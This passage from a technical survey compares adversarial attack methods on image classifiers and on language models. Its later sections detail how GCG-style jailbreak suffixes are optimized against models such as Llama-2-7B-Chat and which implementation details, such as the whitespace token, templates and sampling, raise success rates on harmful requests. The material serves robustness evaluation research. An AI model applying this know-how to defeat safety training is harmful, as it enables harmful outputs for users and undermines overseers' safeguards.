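The second condition catches loops that the first one misses. If an attack repeatedly takes three small steps up and one large step down, 75% of its steps raise the loss, but it makes no progress.

After halving the step, APGD continues from the best point it has found. With ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16 brightness levels. If the attack halved it at all eight checkpoints, it would end at 1/16 of a level.

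APGD's checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the first one in a run of 1,000 iterations comes after 220. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raise the loss more slowly at first but end with a higher loss. A matched comparison therefore has to set the length in advance, because stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations doesn't show how APGD performs when it is set to run for 100.

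### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. This is a demanding test because it compares APGD with whichever version of PGD turned out to be best on each model. The version that was most often the best used momentum and a step size of ε/4. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD.

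The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four of the CIFAR-10 models, using PGD without momentum.

| Defense | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |
| Hidden-space restriction (2019) | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Jacobian regularization (2020) | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 |

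On the model with ordinary adversarial training, APGD leads a sensible fixed step by only 0.3 points. Its advantage is that it avoids large failures. A researcher who always used ε/4 would overestimate robustness by at least 9 points on both the feature-scattering and the hidden-space models, while one who always used 2ε would overestimate it on the Jacobian model. APGD comes close to the best fixed step on three of the four models but does worse on feature scattering, where the very large step works best. Croce and Hein suggest that some defenses distort the loss so much that huge steps, which amount to a partly informed random search, do better than careful gradient ascent.

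APGD's average lead is less than a point and could easily be reversed on newer models. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 often beats an unmodified APGD on newer architectures. APGD is called "parameter-free" because users don't have to tune it, but its designers still chose constants such as 0.75 and the checkpoint schedule, which may suit the models of 2020 better than later ones.

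### Why confident models can stall an attack

Step size can't help if the gradient is zero, which can happen with the standard cross-entropy loss. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

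Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to z_y, and pᵢ with respect to any other logit. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

Each bracket is a useful direction because it raises the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one. But the formula multiplies each bracket by the probability of its wrong class, which is close to zero when the model is confident in the correct class.

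Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class and 2 and 0 for the others. The probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, so the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

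PGD also has this problem when rounding reduces the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image stops changing. In exact arithmetic, PGD would avoid the problem because it ignores the size of the gradient.

Croce and Hein found a model from 2019 on which this happens. It classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. APGD and all six versions of PGD left its accuracy at 78.94% when they used the cross-entropy loss. PGD with a step of ε/4 and a different loss reduced it to 40.28%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made the attack much more effective.

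*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) analyzes the same loss in targeted attacks, where the gradient vanishes at the end of the run instead of the beginning. At first, the model is confident in a class other than the target, and the gradient is approximately the full difference between the two classes' logit gradients. It shrinks only when the model becomes confident in the target. The attack has succeeded by then, but the small gradient makes it hard to strengthen the adversarial example further. The paper's theorem treats the gradient as zero once the target's probability reaches 90%. This is too early, because the weights on the other classes still add up to 0.1, but the conclusion holds at much higher confidence.

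### The margin and difference-of-logits-ratio losses

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, leaves out the softmax:

margin = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

The margin is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probability factor to shrink it. However, the margin and its gradient still depend on the scale of the logits. In the example above, the margin is 2 − 5 = −3, and multiplying the logits by 100 makes it −300. An attack that uses the size of the gradient would need different settings for the original and rescaled models, although they make identical decisions.

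Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing by another difference between logits:

DLR = (max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is −3/5 = −0.6 at either scale. The targeted version replaces max zᵢ with the target's logit and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, if the target had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size and the loss would stay at −1.

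The table gives average robust accuracy in percent on the same 43 models. PGD uses momentum and a step of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. A paper that compared APGD using DLR with PGD using cross-entropy would report a gain of 6.3 points, most of which could be achieved by changing PGD's loss. But two models account for almost two thirds of the 4.4 points, and on most models the choice of loss matters much less. One of the two is the model on which every cross-entropy attack got stuck. On the other, the switch lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 85.7% to 0.5%.

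No single loss is always best. On one strong CIFAR-10 model, APGD reduces robust accuracy to 59.86% with cross-entropy and 61.13% with the margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Using both cross-entropy and DLR in the same run lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points compared with using one loss.

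How much the choice of loss matters also depends on the step size. On the model where cross-entropy got stuck, PGD without momentum left 40.4% accuracy with the margin loss and 57.5% with DLR when the step was ε/10. At 2ε, the gap shrank from 17 points to 2. A comparison at ε/10 alone would have suggested that DLR was far worse.

### Choosing a target for each restart

The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, so an attack can get stuck pursuing a class that never overtakes the correct one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a classifier that has three classes and one input value. Moving the input right brings one wrong class closer to the correct class but never past it, while moving left lets the other wrong class overtake it. An attack that starts at random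 has a 50% chance of moving left and succeeding, and two restarts raise this to 75%.

Their method, MultiTargeted, targets a different wrong class t on each restart by maximizing z_t − z_y. In the example, it always succeeds within two restarts. They prove that trying every wrong class this way always finds the best attack if the classifier is linear and the region of allowed changes is convex. Real networks aren't linear, but many adversarially trained ones are close to linear near each image.

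Gowal and colleagues gave MultiTargeted and PGD the same number of gradient computations. They tuned PGD by grid search, trying a set of combinations of settings, but used one fixed configuration for MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted still did better on CIFAR-10, reducing the accuracy of a well-known model from Mądry's laboratory to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. This small lead is more convincing than most because the tuning favored PGD.

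On MNIST, the tuned PGD won by 88.21% to 88.43% in accuracy under attack, where lower is better. It also beat the previous record of 88.42%, set by the more complicated Interval Attack. The public leaderboard listed the same model at 89.62% for PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and tuning lowered this to 89.03% without adding steps or restarts. About half of the Interval Attack's apparent lead over PGD therefore came from PGD's settings. The rest disappeared when PGD used far more computation, 1.8 million gradients per image.

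### Starting from more varied points

Restarting an attack from random points adds little variety, because adding random noise to an image barely changes the model's output. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) instead uses output-diversified initialization (ODI). For each restart, ODI picks a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the attack from the resulting image. With two steps, the average distance between the outputs at different starting points was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for random noise.

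Tashiro and colleagues subtracted ODI's two steps from the step count of the attack that followed, so that both methods computed the same number of gradients. ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. They also compared a tuned version of ODI with the results of Gowal and colleagues. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results with the number of gradients per image, calculated as steps times restarts.

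| Attack | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 200 | 45.18 |
| PGD, run by Tashiro and colleagues | 400 | 46.06 |
| PGD with ODI | 400 | 44.45 |
| PGD with ODI, tuned | 3,000 | 44.00 |
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51 |
| MultiTargeted | 180,000 | 44.05 |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD | 200,000 | 44.03 |

ODI needed only 400 gradients to match what tuned PGD achieved with 180,000, which is strong evidence that better starting points help on this model. The size of the gain is less certain. Tashiro and colleagues' PGD baseline was weaker than Gowal's, which used half as many gradients, and ODI's lead falls from 1.6 points to 0.7 when measured against Gowal's. Tashiro and colleagues chose the margin loss to strengthen all their attacks, but in Croce and Hein's tests on an adversarially trained model from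 the same laboratory, PGD did about a point better with cross-entropy.

Tashiro and colleagues also say that tuned ODI takes 50 times less computation than the best previous attack. In the table, the ratio is over 60, but both figures compare only the total computation each attack used. MultiTargeted may have brought accuracy close to 44.05% long before its 180,000th gradient, so a fairer test would have stopped it at 3,000 gradients. Their claim that even untuned ODI beats tuned PGD holds only for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, untuned ODI reduced accuracy to 90.21% and tuned PGD reduced it to 88.21%, though PGD used over 2,000 times as much computation.

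### Tuning an older attack

Unequal tuning can make an attack appear to beat itself. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) give a good example in *HO-FMN*, though they meant to show something else. The team, which includes three of the four inventors of FMN, tuned FMN, a minimum-norm attack from 2021, and compared the tuned version with the default one and with APGD.

They first made FMN's loss, optimizer and step-size schedule interchangeable, which gave 12 configurations. For each configuration and model, they ran 32 trials of Bayesian optimization to minimize the median perturbation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. They then tested the attacks on 1,000 separate images per data set. The table averages robust accuracy over their 12 models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using the configuration that ranked first in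 tuning.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| FMN, default settings | 66.5 |
| APGD, better of two losses on each model | 64.3 |
| FMN, tuned | 64.0 |

Tuning improves FMN by 2.6 points, though the algorithm stays basically the same. If the team had given the tuned version a new name and compared it only with the default, readers could have mistaken this gain for the benefit of a new algorithm. APGD also beats default FMN on all 12 models, so a paper introducing APGD could have claimed a clear advance over FMN, but tuning FMN removes APGD's whole lead.

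It is less clear that tuned FMN is better than APGD. Mura and colleagues report that it beats APGD on ten of the 12 models, but for CIFAR-10 they count whichever of three tuned configurations did best on the test images. The configuration that ranked first in tuning wins on seven models, ties on one and loses on four. The average lead is 0.3 percentage points, or three images in a thousand.

Most of FMN's improvement probably did not come from a better loss. On three of the CIFAR-10 models, the same optimizer and schedule reached the top three with both DLR and FMN's original margin loss. After tuning, the median perturbations with the two losses differed by less than 1%. However, the team had also changed how FMN scales its gradients and did not test that change separately. The tuned settings also may not be the best available, because on three of the 12 models the top configuration's learning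 rate was at the edge of the search range.

The headline comparison also leaves out tuning time. Mura and colleagues report that FMN finds minimum perturbations for 128 images in about 5 seconds, while APGD takes 18 to 20 seconds to search over five perturbation sizes. But tuning one FMN configuration took 263 seconds. At that rate, tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes for each model. FMN saves roughly 14 seconds per batch, so it would have to attack more than 25,000 images to make up for the full search, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. Someone who reused one good configuration would make up the tuning time after about 2,400 images.

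### When needing less tuning is an advance

Comparing attacks after tuning is arguably unfair to methods that work well without it. Most users run an attack with its default settings, so one that does well with them is more useful in practice. This is a good argument for APGD, which came within 0.3 points of FMN without any tuning, even though FMN was tuned with 384 trials per model. Someone who wants to test one model once should probably run APGD.

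But needing less tuning is a different advantage from searching better, and a comparison should show which one a new attack has. One way is to plot each attack's result against the number of tuning trials, starting with the defaults. An attack that needs less tuning would lead after few trials, and one that searches better would still lead after many. In the language-model tests, several other attacks beat GCG at their default settings, but not after GCG was given the same tuning.

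Claims of low sensitivity also need evidence. Gowal and colleagues say they kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed because it was less sensitive than other versions of PGD, and its wins over a tuned baseline support this claim. Tashiro and colleagues tested sensitivity directly with ten combinations of ODI's step size and number of steps, and average robust accuracy varied by only 0.05 points. However, they used only one CIFAR-10 model and did not vary the settings of the PGD run that follows ODI. For their record results, they changed those settings too, and chose different optimizers for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

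Even researchers who want to tune fairly have to decide what counts as equal effort. Ciosek and colleagues tested attacks on the internal vectors that represent a language model's input, comparing PGD with their version of it that uses predicted gradients. They tried the same four step sizes for both and chose the best one for each method on data they did not use for testing. But their method also has a gradient predictor, for which they searched more than 150 combinations of settings. PGD has no predictor, so giving both methods the same number of trials would leave fewer for each of the new method's settings. Reporting the total computation used for tuning would at least let readers see how much effort went into each result.

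## Experiments on stopping rules, restarts and the returned candidate

An attack's success rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on when the attack stops and which candidate it returns, even if the loss, step size, tuning and search method stay the same.

### Three meanings of early stopping

Researchers use "early stopping" for three different things in attacks. (The term has yet another meaning in the training of defended models.)

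An attack can stop at its first success, which saves computation on easy inputs without losing any successes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in a simple baseline that adds ten random tokens to a prompt and redraws them until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. The rule suits transfer attacks less well, because an image that only just fools the surrogate may not fool the target.

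An attack can also stop when progress stalls, for example when the loss hasn't improved for 20 steps. This saves computation on inputs that the attack would never break, but it loses any successes that would have come after a plateau. APGD responds to a stall by halving its step size instead of stopping.

Finally, an attack can run out of steps before it converges. Hou and colleagues use "early stopping" to mean cutting the number of iterations to fit a compute budget. This saves compute but lowers the success rate, especially for attacks that start slowly, so a convention such as running every transfer attack for ten iterations can change how the attacks rank.

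Suppose attacks A and B can each take up to 100 steps on each of ten inputs. A breaks six inputs at step 10 but fails on the other four, where its loss stops improving by step 30. B breaks eight inputs at step 50 and makes slow progress on the other two without breaking them. The table divides each attack's total steps, including steps on inputs it failed to break, by its number of successes.

| Stopping rule | A: successes | A: steps per success | B: successes | B: steps per success |
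|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run 100 steps | 6 | 167 | 8 | 125 |
| Halt at first success | 6 | 77 | 8 | 75 |
| Halt at first success or stall | 6 | 30 | 8 | 75 |
| Halt at first success, cut off at 40 steps | 6 | 37 | 0 | – |

With the stall rule, A uses less than half as many steps per success as B, but B still breaks two more inputs within 100 steps. Steps per success is more relevant to an attacker who doesn't care which inputs break, while success at a fixed budget is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know how many inputs are vulnerable. A paper that averaged steps over successful inputs only would report 10 for A and 50 for B, which leaves out the steps used on failures.

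### Returning the last point or the best one

Suppose a PGD run produces the following margins. As before, a positive margin means that the model misclassifies the image.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −3.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The attack finds adversarial examples at steps 2 and 4. The evaluator counts the image as robust if the code returns the last point, but counts a success if the code returns the best point. Stopping at the first adversarial example would also produce a success, after only two steps.

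*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure "silent success" and shows that PGD returned the last point in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. Keeping the best point takes almost no extra computation, and a wrapper like AttackBench's can do it without changing the attack's code.

Silent success is one of six indicators that Pintor and colleagues use to detect failed attacks.

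| Indicator | Warning sign | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | Replace the faulty part's derivative with a usable approximation |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point |
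| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving at the end | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a surrogate but not the defended model | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on perturbation size | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimization, they divide the improvement in the best loss over the last k steps by its total improvement during the run:

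D = |best loss at the end − best loss k steps earlier| / (total improvement in best loss)

They use k = 10 and flag a run if D is at least 1%. In the short run above, with k = 2, the best margin rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the last two steps, out of a total rise of 3.6, so D is 5.6% and the run needed more steps. The unconstrained test works because an attack with no size limit could turn the image into one of another class, so if the attack still fails, the search must be at fault.

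Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defenses on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Defense | Main fixes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Use logits instead of the softmax | 95 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Average over noise, return the best point, take more steps | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Average over noise, return the best point, take more steps | 32 | 0 |
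| Ensemble diversity | Take 100 steps instead of 10 | 48 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Normalize the gradient, take 100 steps instead of 50 | 77 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Approximate the defense's gradient, aim for confident errors | 74 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Take more steps, avoid the class for rejected inputs | 75 | 3 |

The results for distillation and ensemble diversity each come from a single fix. In the ensemble case, the entire 48% was due to stopping the attack too soon. The other repairs combine several fixes, so their results don't show how much each fix contributed.

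The silent-success indicator fired on 23% of images for k-Winners-Take-All. If that is a share of all 100 images, returning the best point would by itself have lowered accuracy from 67% to about 44%. For the random transformations, the indicator fired on 33% of images, enough to account for all of the original 32% accuracy. But that defense changes each image at random, so a point may fool the model on one evaluation and not on the next. Checking every point in a run therefore gives the attack more chances to succeed by luck.

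On k-Winners-Take-All, the repaired PGD also beat APGD, which left 35% accuracy with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR. Because the repaired PGD averaged over 2,000 noisy samples and used far more computation, this result doesn't show that PGD is the better algorithm. None of the indicators fired on two models that Pintor and colleagues believed had sound evaluations, but they warn that a stronger attack might still succeed when no indicator fires.

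### When the lowest loss is not a success

For an image, the margin shows directly whether the attack has succeeded. The token-forcing loss is less reliable, because a suffix can make most of the target answer likely while the model is still more likely to open with a refusal. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that failed suffixes with a low overall loss had a much higher loss on the first target token than on later ones. *Don't Say No* (2024) reports that in a 500-step GCG run, the suffix with the highest success rate did not have the lowest loss, either in the last step or over the whole run.

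Liao and Sun ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 30 harmful requests. Trying only the lowest-loss suffix from each run succeeded on 20% of requests, while trying every candidate succeeded on 77%. The higher rate reflects a much looser success criterion applied to the same search. For each request where the attack succeeded, an average of about 12,000 suffixes worked, roughly one in twenty of those GCG sampled. Trying every candidate would also more than double the computation, because the model must process each prompt again and generate an answer of up to 100 tokens.

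The number of suffixes tried also explains most of the reported lead of AmpleGCG, a language model that Liao and Sun trained to write suffixes. On 100 test requests, AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% with 257 suffixes per request, while a single GCG suffix optimized on many requests at once succeeded on 39%. When Liao and Sun tried 257 suffixes from the GCG run, its success rate rose to 94%, which cut AmpleGCG's lead from 60 points to 5. AmpleGCG has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 7 minutes compared with 6 hours for GCG, although training it first required many GCG runs.

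### One long run or several short ones

A researcher with 1,000 steps to spend can run an attack once for 1,000 steps or ten times for 100. If each short run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, at least one of ten short runs succeeds 89% of the time, so one long run is better only if its success rate is above 89%. But p depends on the length of each run. Attack B in the earlier example needs 50 steps, so it would never succeed if its 100 steps were split into three equal runs.

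The formula also overestimates the benefit of restarts whenever p is an average over inputs of different difficulty. Suppose half the inputs have p = 0.4 and the other half can't be broken. The average is still 0.2, but ten runs break only about 50% of inputs instead of 89%.

Random restarts on any one input are independent, both in Howe and colleagues' random-token baseline and in PGD from random starting points. But if nearly all the starting points lead to the same maximum, p is close to 0 or 1 and restarting changes little. Runs are not independent when one affects the next, as when an attack continues from the best suffix found so far.

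Runs that target different wrong classes can help more than random restarts. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of APGD with nine runs that each targeted a different wrong class. The targeted runs lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9% on one 2020 defense, but only from 60.6% to 59.5% on a strong adversarially trained model. The targeted runs used 900 iterations instead of 500, which might explain the one-point gain but probably not the 12.5-point gain.

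On another model, the defense's developers had reported 52.81% accuracy after 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 52.84% with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries from an attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack's varied set of attacks was therefore about as strong as the 180 restarts, although far fewer restarts might have been enough.

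### Breadth in GCG-style search

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested restarts for GCG with the total held at 500 updates. Their method, BOSS, makes ten runs of 30 updates, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 more. To find one suffix that works for many requests, they optimized on 20 harmful requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tested the suffix on 200 other requests with that model and seven target models.

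BOSS also changes how the attack chooses suffixes. It scores them on how many requests have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest half, not only on the average loss. Xiao and colleagues tested this scoring separately for the two choices BOSS makes, which are picking four suffixes to continue and picking one to return.

The table gives average success rates in percent on the seven target models.

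These averages are the means of the paper's per-model results and differ by up to 5 points from the averages printed in the paper. MC-GCG is the attack that Xiao and colleagues call I-GCG, and GJO is a 2025 variant that loosens the target answer.

| Attack | One long run | BOSS, new scoring for continuing only | BOSS, new scoring for returning only | Full BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 52.7 | 56.2 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
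| MC-GCG | 54.6 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| GJO | 58.8 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 73.5 |

Full BOSS beats one long run by about 15 points on average, but most of this gain depends on how it chooses the returned suffix. When the attack returned the suffix with the lowest average loss, searching more broadly raised success by 3.6 points for GCG, 1.0 for MC-GCG and nothing for GJO. Breadth helped more on Llama-2 itself, where the broader search with lowest-loss selection raised GCG's success from 43.7% to 55.0%, and full BOSS reached 78.7%. Xiao and colleagues did not report applying BOSS's scoring to suffixes from one long run. That test would show how much of the gain requires a broader search.

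They also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 updates. Several runs generally worked better than one, but the success rate often peaked at around ten runs and then fell. If each initial run takes 30 updates, 16 runs use 480 and leave only 20 for continuing the best suffixes. They measured this on the test requests, so if they chose ten runs based on the result, the headline success rates are slightly too high.

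BOSS cut GCG's running time from 471 to 195 minutes, even though both made the same number of updates. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but 500 updates with the same number of candidates should take about as long with or without stages, unless some of the updates run in parallel. BOSS also did better in a second set of results, with suffixes optimized on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, but the standard deviations there are placeholders, according to the caption.

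### Where more steps stop helping

Restarts are most useful when a single run has stopped improving. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, and its loss leveled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes. APGD reached a higher loss, so the fixed step size caused the plateau, not a lack of stronger adversarial examples. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern inside an adversarially trained classifier, where each layer's activations changed by about 1% or less per step from the fourth PGD step onwards.

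GCG takes longer to level off, and how long depends on how researchers measure success. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* compares 5 and 250 steps on 100 harmful requests and counts an attack as successful if any sampled answer is harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | 1 answer, 5 steps | 1 answer, 250 steps | 50 answers, 5 steps | 50 answers, 250 steps |
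|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 | 20 | 44 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 37 | 46 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defense | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 0 | 4 | 4 | 52 |

Going from 5 to 250 steps adds at most 15 points when the evaluator samples one answer, but it adds 48 points on Llama 2 when the evaluator samples 50. An attack can therefore seem to have leveled off only because the evaluator sampled too few answers. On Llama 3.1, 5 steps with 50 answers beat 250 steps with one answer, 46% to 37%. A GCG step takes about as much computation as 92 answers, so the shorter attack used roughly one forty-fifth of the computation, although it had 50 chances to succeed instead of one.

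The same study tested whether later prompts were better than the first one. Of five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. For the others, a longer run that samples an answer at every step may succeed more often mainly because it makes more attempts.

Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 iterations against adversarially trained language models that classify text. Success rose smoothly with computation, with no clear plateau. They plotted it on a scale based on the odds of success, which makes steady progress easier to see near 100%. If each doubling of computation doubled the odds, for example, success would rise from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%, with a smaller gain in percentage points each time.

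A cut-off that is long enough for an ordinary model may also be too short for a defended one. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and adversarial training made GCG harder to optimize. The attack needed more steps, longer suffixes and sometimes a hand-made starting point. Finding one suffix took an average of 12 hours on an A100 graphics card. Evaluators who stop GCG after the same number of steps on every model may therefore mistake slower progress for robustness.

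## Experiments on implementation details in language-model attacks

Two research teams can run the same algorithm for the same number of steps and get very different results, because the surrounding code determines the model's input and the attack's target response. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists the success rates that five papers report for GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%.

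### What the published figures measured

These figures come from different experiments. The table describes four of them, all of which used harmful requests from AdvBench, a set that Zou and colleagues released with GCG.

| Paper | Success (%) | Suffixes | Requests tested | Steps | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88 | One for 25 requests | The same 25 | 500 | Reasonable attempt, with some human judgment |
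| Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack* | 68 | One per request | 50 | Up to 500 | GPT-4 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN* | 43 | One per request | 520 | 1,000 | A language model |
| Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter* | 24 | One per request | 312 | Original settings where applicable | No refusal phrases |

The list attributes the 33% to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose paper is also titled *AutoDAN* but describes a different attack. They ran GCG for 500 steps and used GPT-4 to judge Llama 2's answers.

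The 88% is the success rate of a single suffix on the 25 requests that the attack used to optimize it. The same suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each request, as the other papers in the table did, GCG succeeded on only 56%. This comparison narrows the range to 24–68%.

The range widens again when the tests of success are also more similar. When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of 90%, Liu and colleagues 45%, and Paulus and colleagues 24%. The number of steps doesn't explain the differences either, because Liu and colleagues ran GCG for twice as many steps as Zou's team and got a lower rate.

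The next table compares these results with those for Vicuna-7B. Each attack optimized a separate suffix for each request. Success in the last three rows was determined by checking responses for refusal phrases.

| Paper | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 99 | 56 |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | 97 | 45 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 99 | 24 |

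The four papers report results within three points of each other on Vicuna, although they did not all use the same version of the model. Vicuna is so easy to attack that even a poorly configured GCG would probably succeed. Llama 2 is much harder to attack, so small faults in the set-up can affect the results more.

One known difference is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Zhu and colleagues explain that Zou's team used Llama 2's original default prompt, while their own experiments used an empty one to match official guidelines from August 2023. FastChat, a library that formats conversations for language models, made the empty prompt its default in version 0.2.24. After that update, anyone who relied on the default would have attacked a model with a different system prompt.

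The largest discrepancy is in suffixes optimized for many requests at once. Paulus and colleagues found that GCG suffixes of this kind succeeded on 0.3% of the requests used to optimize them and 1.0% of new ones, averaged over three runs. The original paper reported 88% and 84%, even though its test of success was probably stricter. A gap of more than 80 points is more likely to come from a fault or a difference in formatting than from chance.

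### A missing whitespace token

These papers differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, changed details of GCG's implementation and measured the effect. They ran it for 250 steps on the first 100 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. They tested the current suffix after each step and counted a request as a success if any of these suffixes worked, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those above.

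Llama 2 starts each answer with a whitespace token. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to the target answer, so researchers have to insert it themselves. In tests on 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 91% with the token and 63% without it, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

A hypothetical example shows why one token matters so much. Suppose a suffix has already made the model likely to comply. The model gives the whitespace token a probability of 0.999 and then gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8. If the target includes both tokens, they contribute −log 0.999 − log 0.8, or about 0.22, to the token-forcing loss. If the target starts directly with "Sure", that token has a probability of at most 0.001, because the whitespace token has a probability of 0.999 at the same position. "Sure" then contributes at least 6.9 to the loss, even though the model is just as likely to comply.

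A misaligned GCG attack has to make the model stop producing whitespace, which brings it no closer to a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues found that the correctly aligned attack quickly reached less than half the loss of the misaligned one. The error is hard to notice because the software usually removes the whitespace when it converts tokens back into text. The researchers advise developers to compare the model's answers with the target token by token.

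### Templates, token filters and rounding

A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with 100 requests and 250 steps. The first row of the table is the reference set-up, and the other rows show what changed relative to it.

| Set-up | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77 |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85 |
| Token filter from nanoGCG | 78 |
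| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73 |
| 8-bit weights | 71 |
| No system message | 47 |

A chat template wraps each message in markers that identify the speaker, and it may add a system message. Models are trained on a particular format, so changing it can alter the probability of every token in the answer. An attack that uses a different template is in effect run against a slightly different model.

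The token filter excludes suffixes whose token sequences a user could not produce by typing. GCG chooses tokens directly, but a user sends text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, GCG might choose "to" followed by "day", but the tokenizer may turn the text "today" into a single token. The model would then receive a different input from the one that GCG tested.

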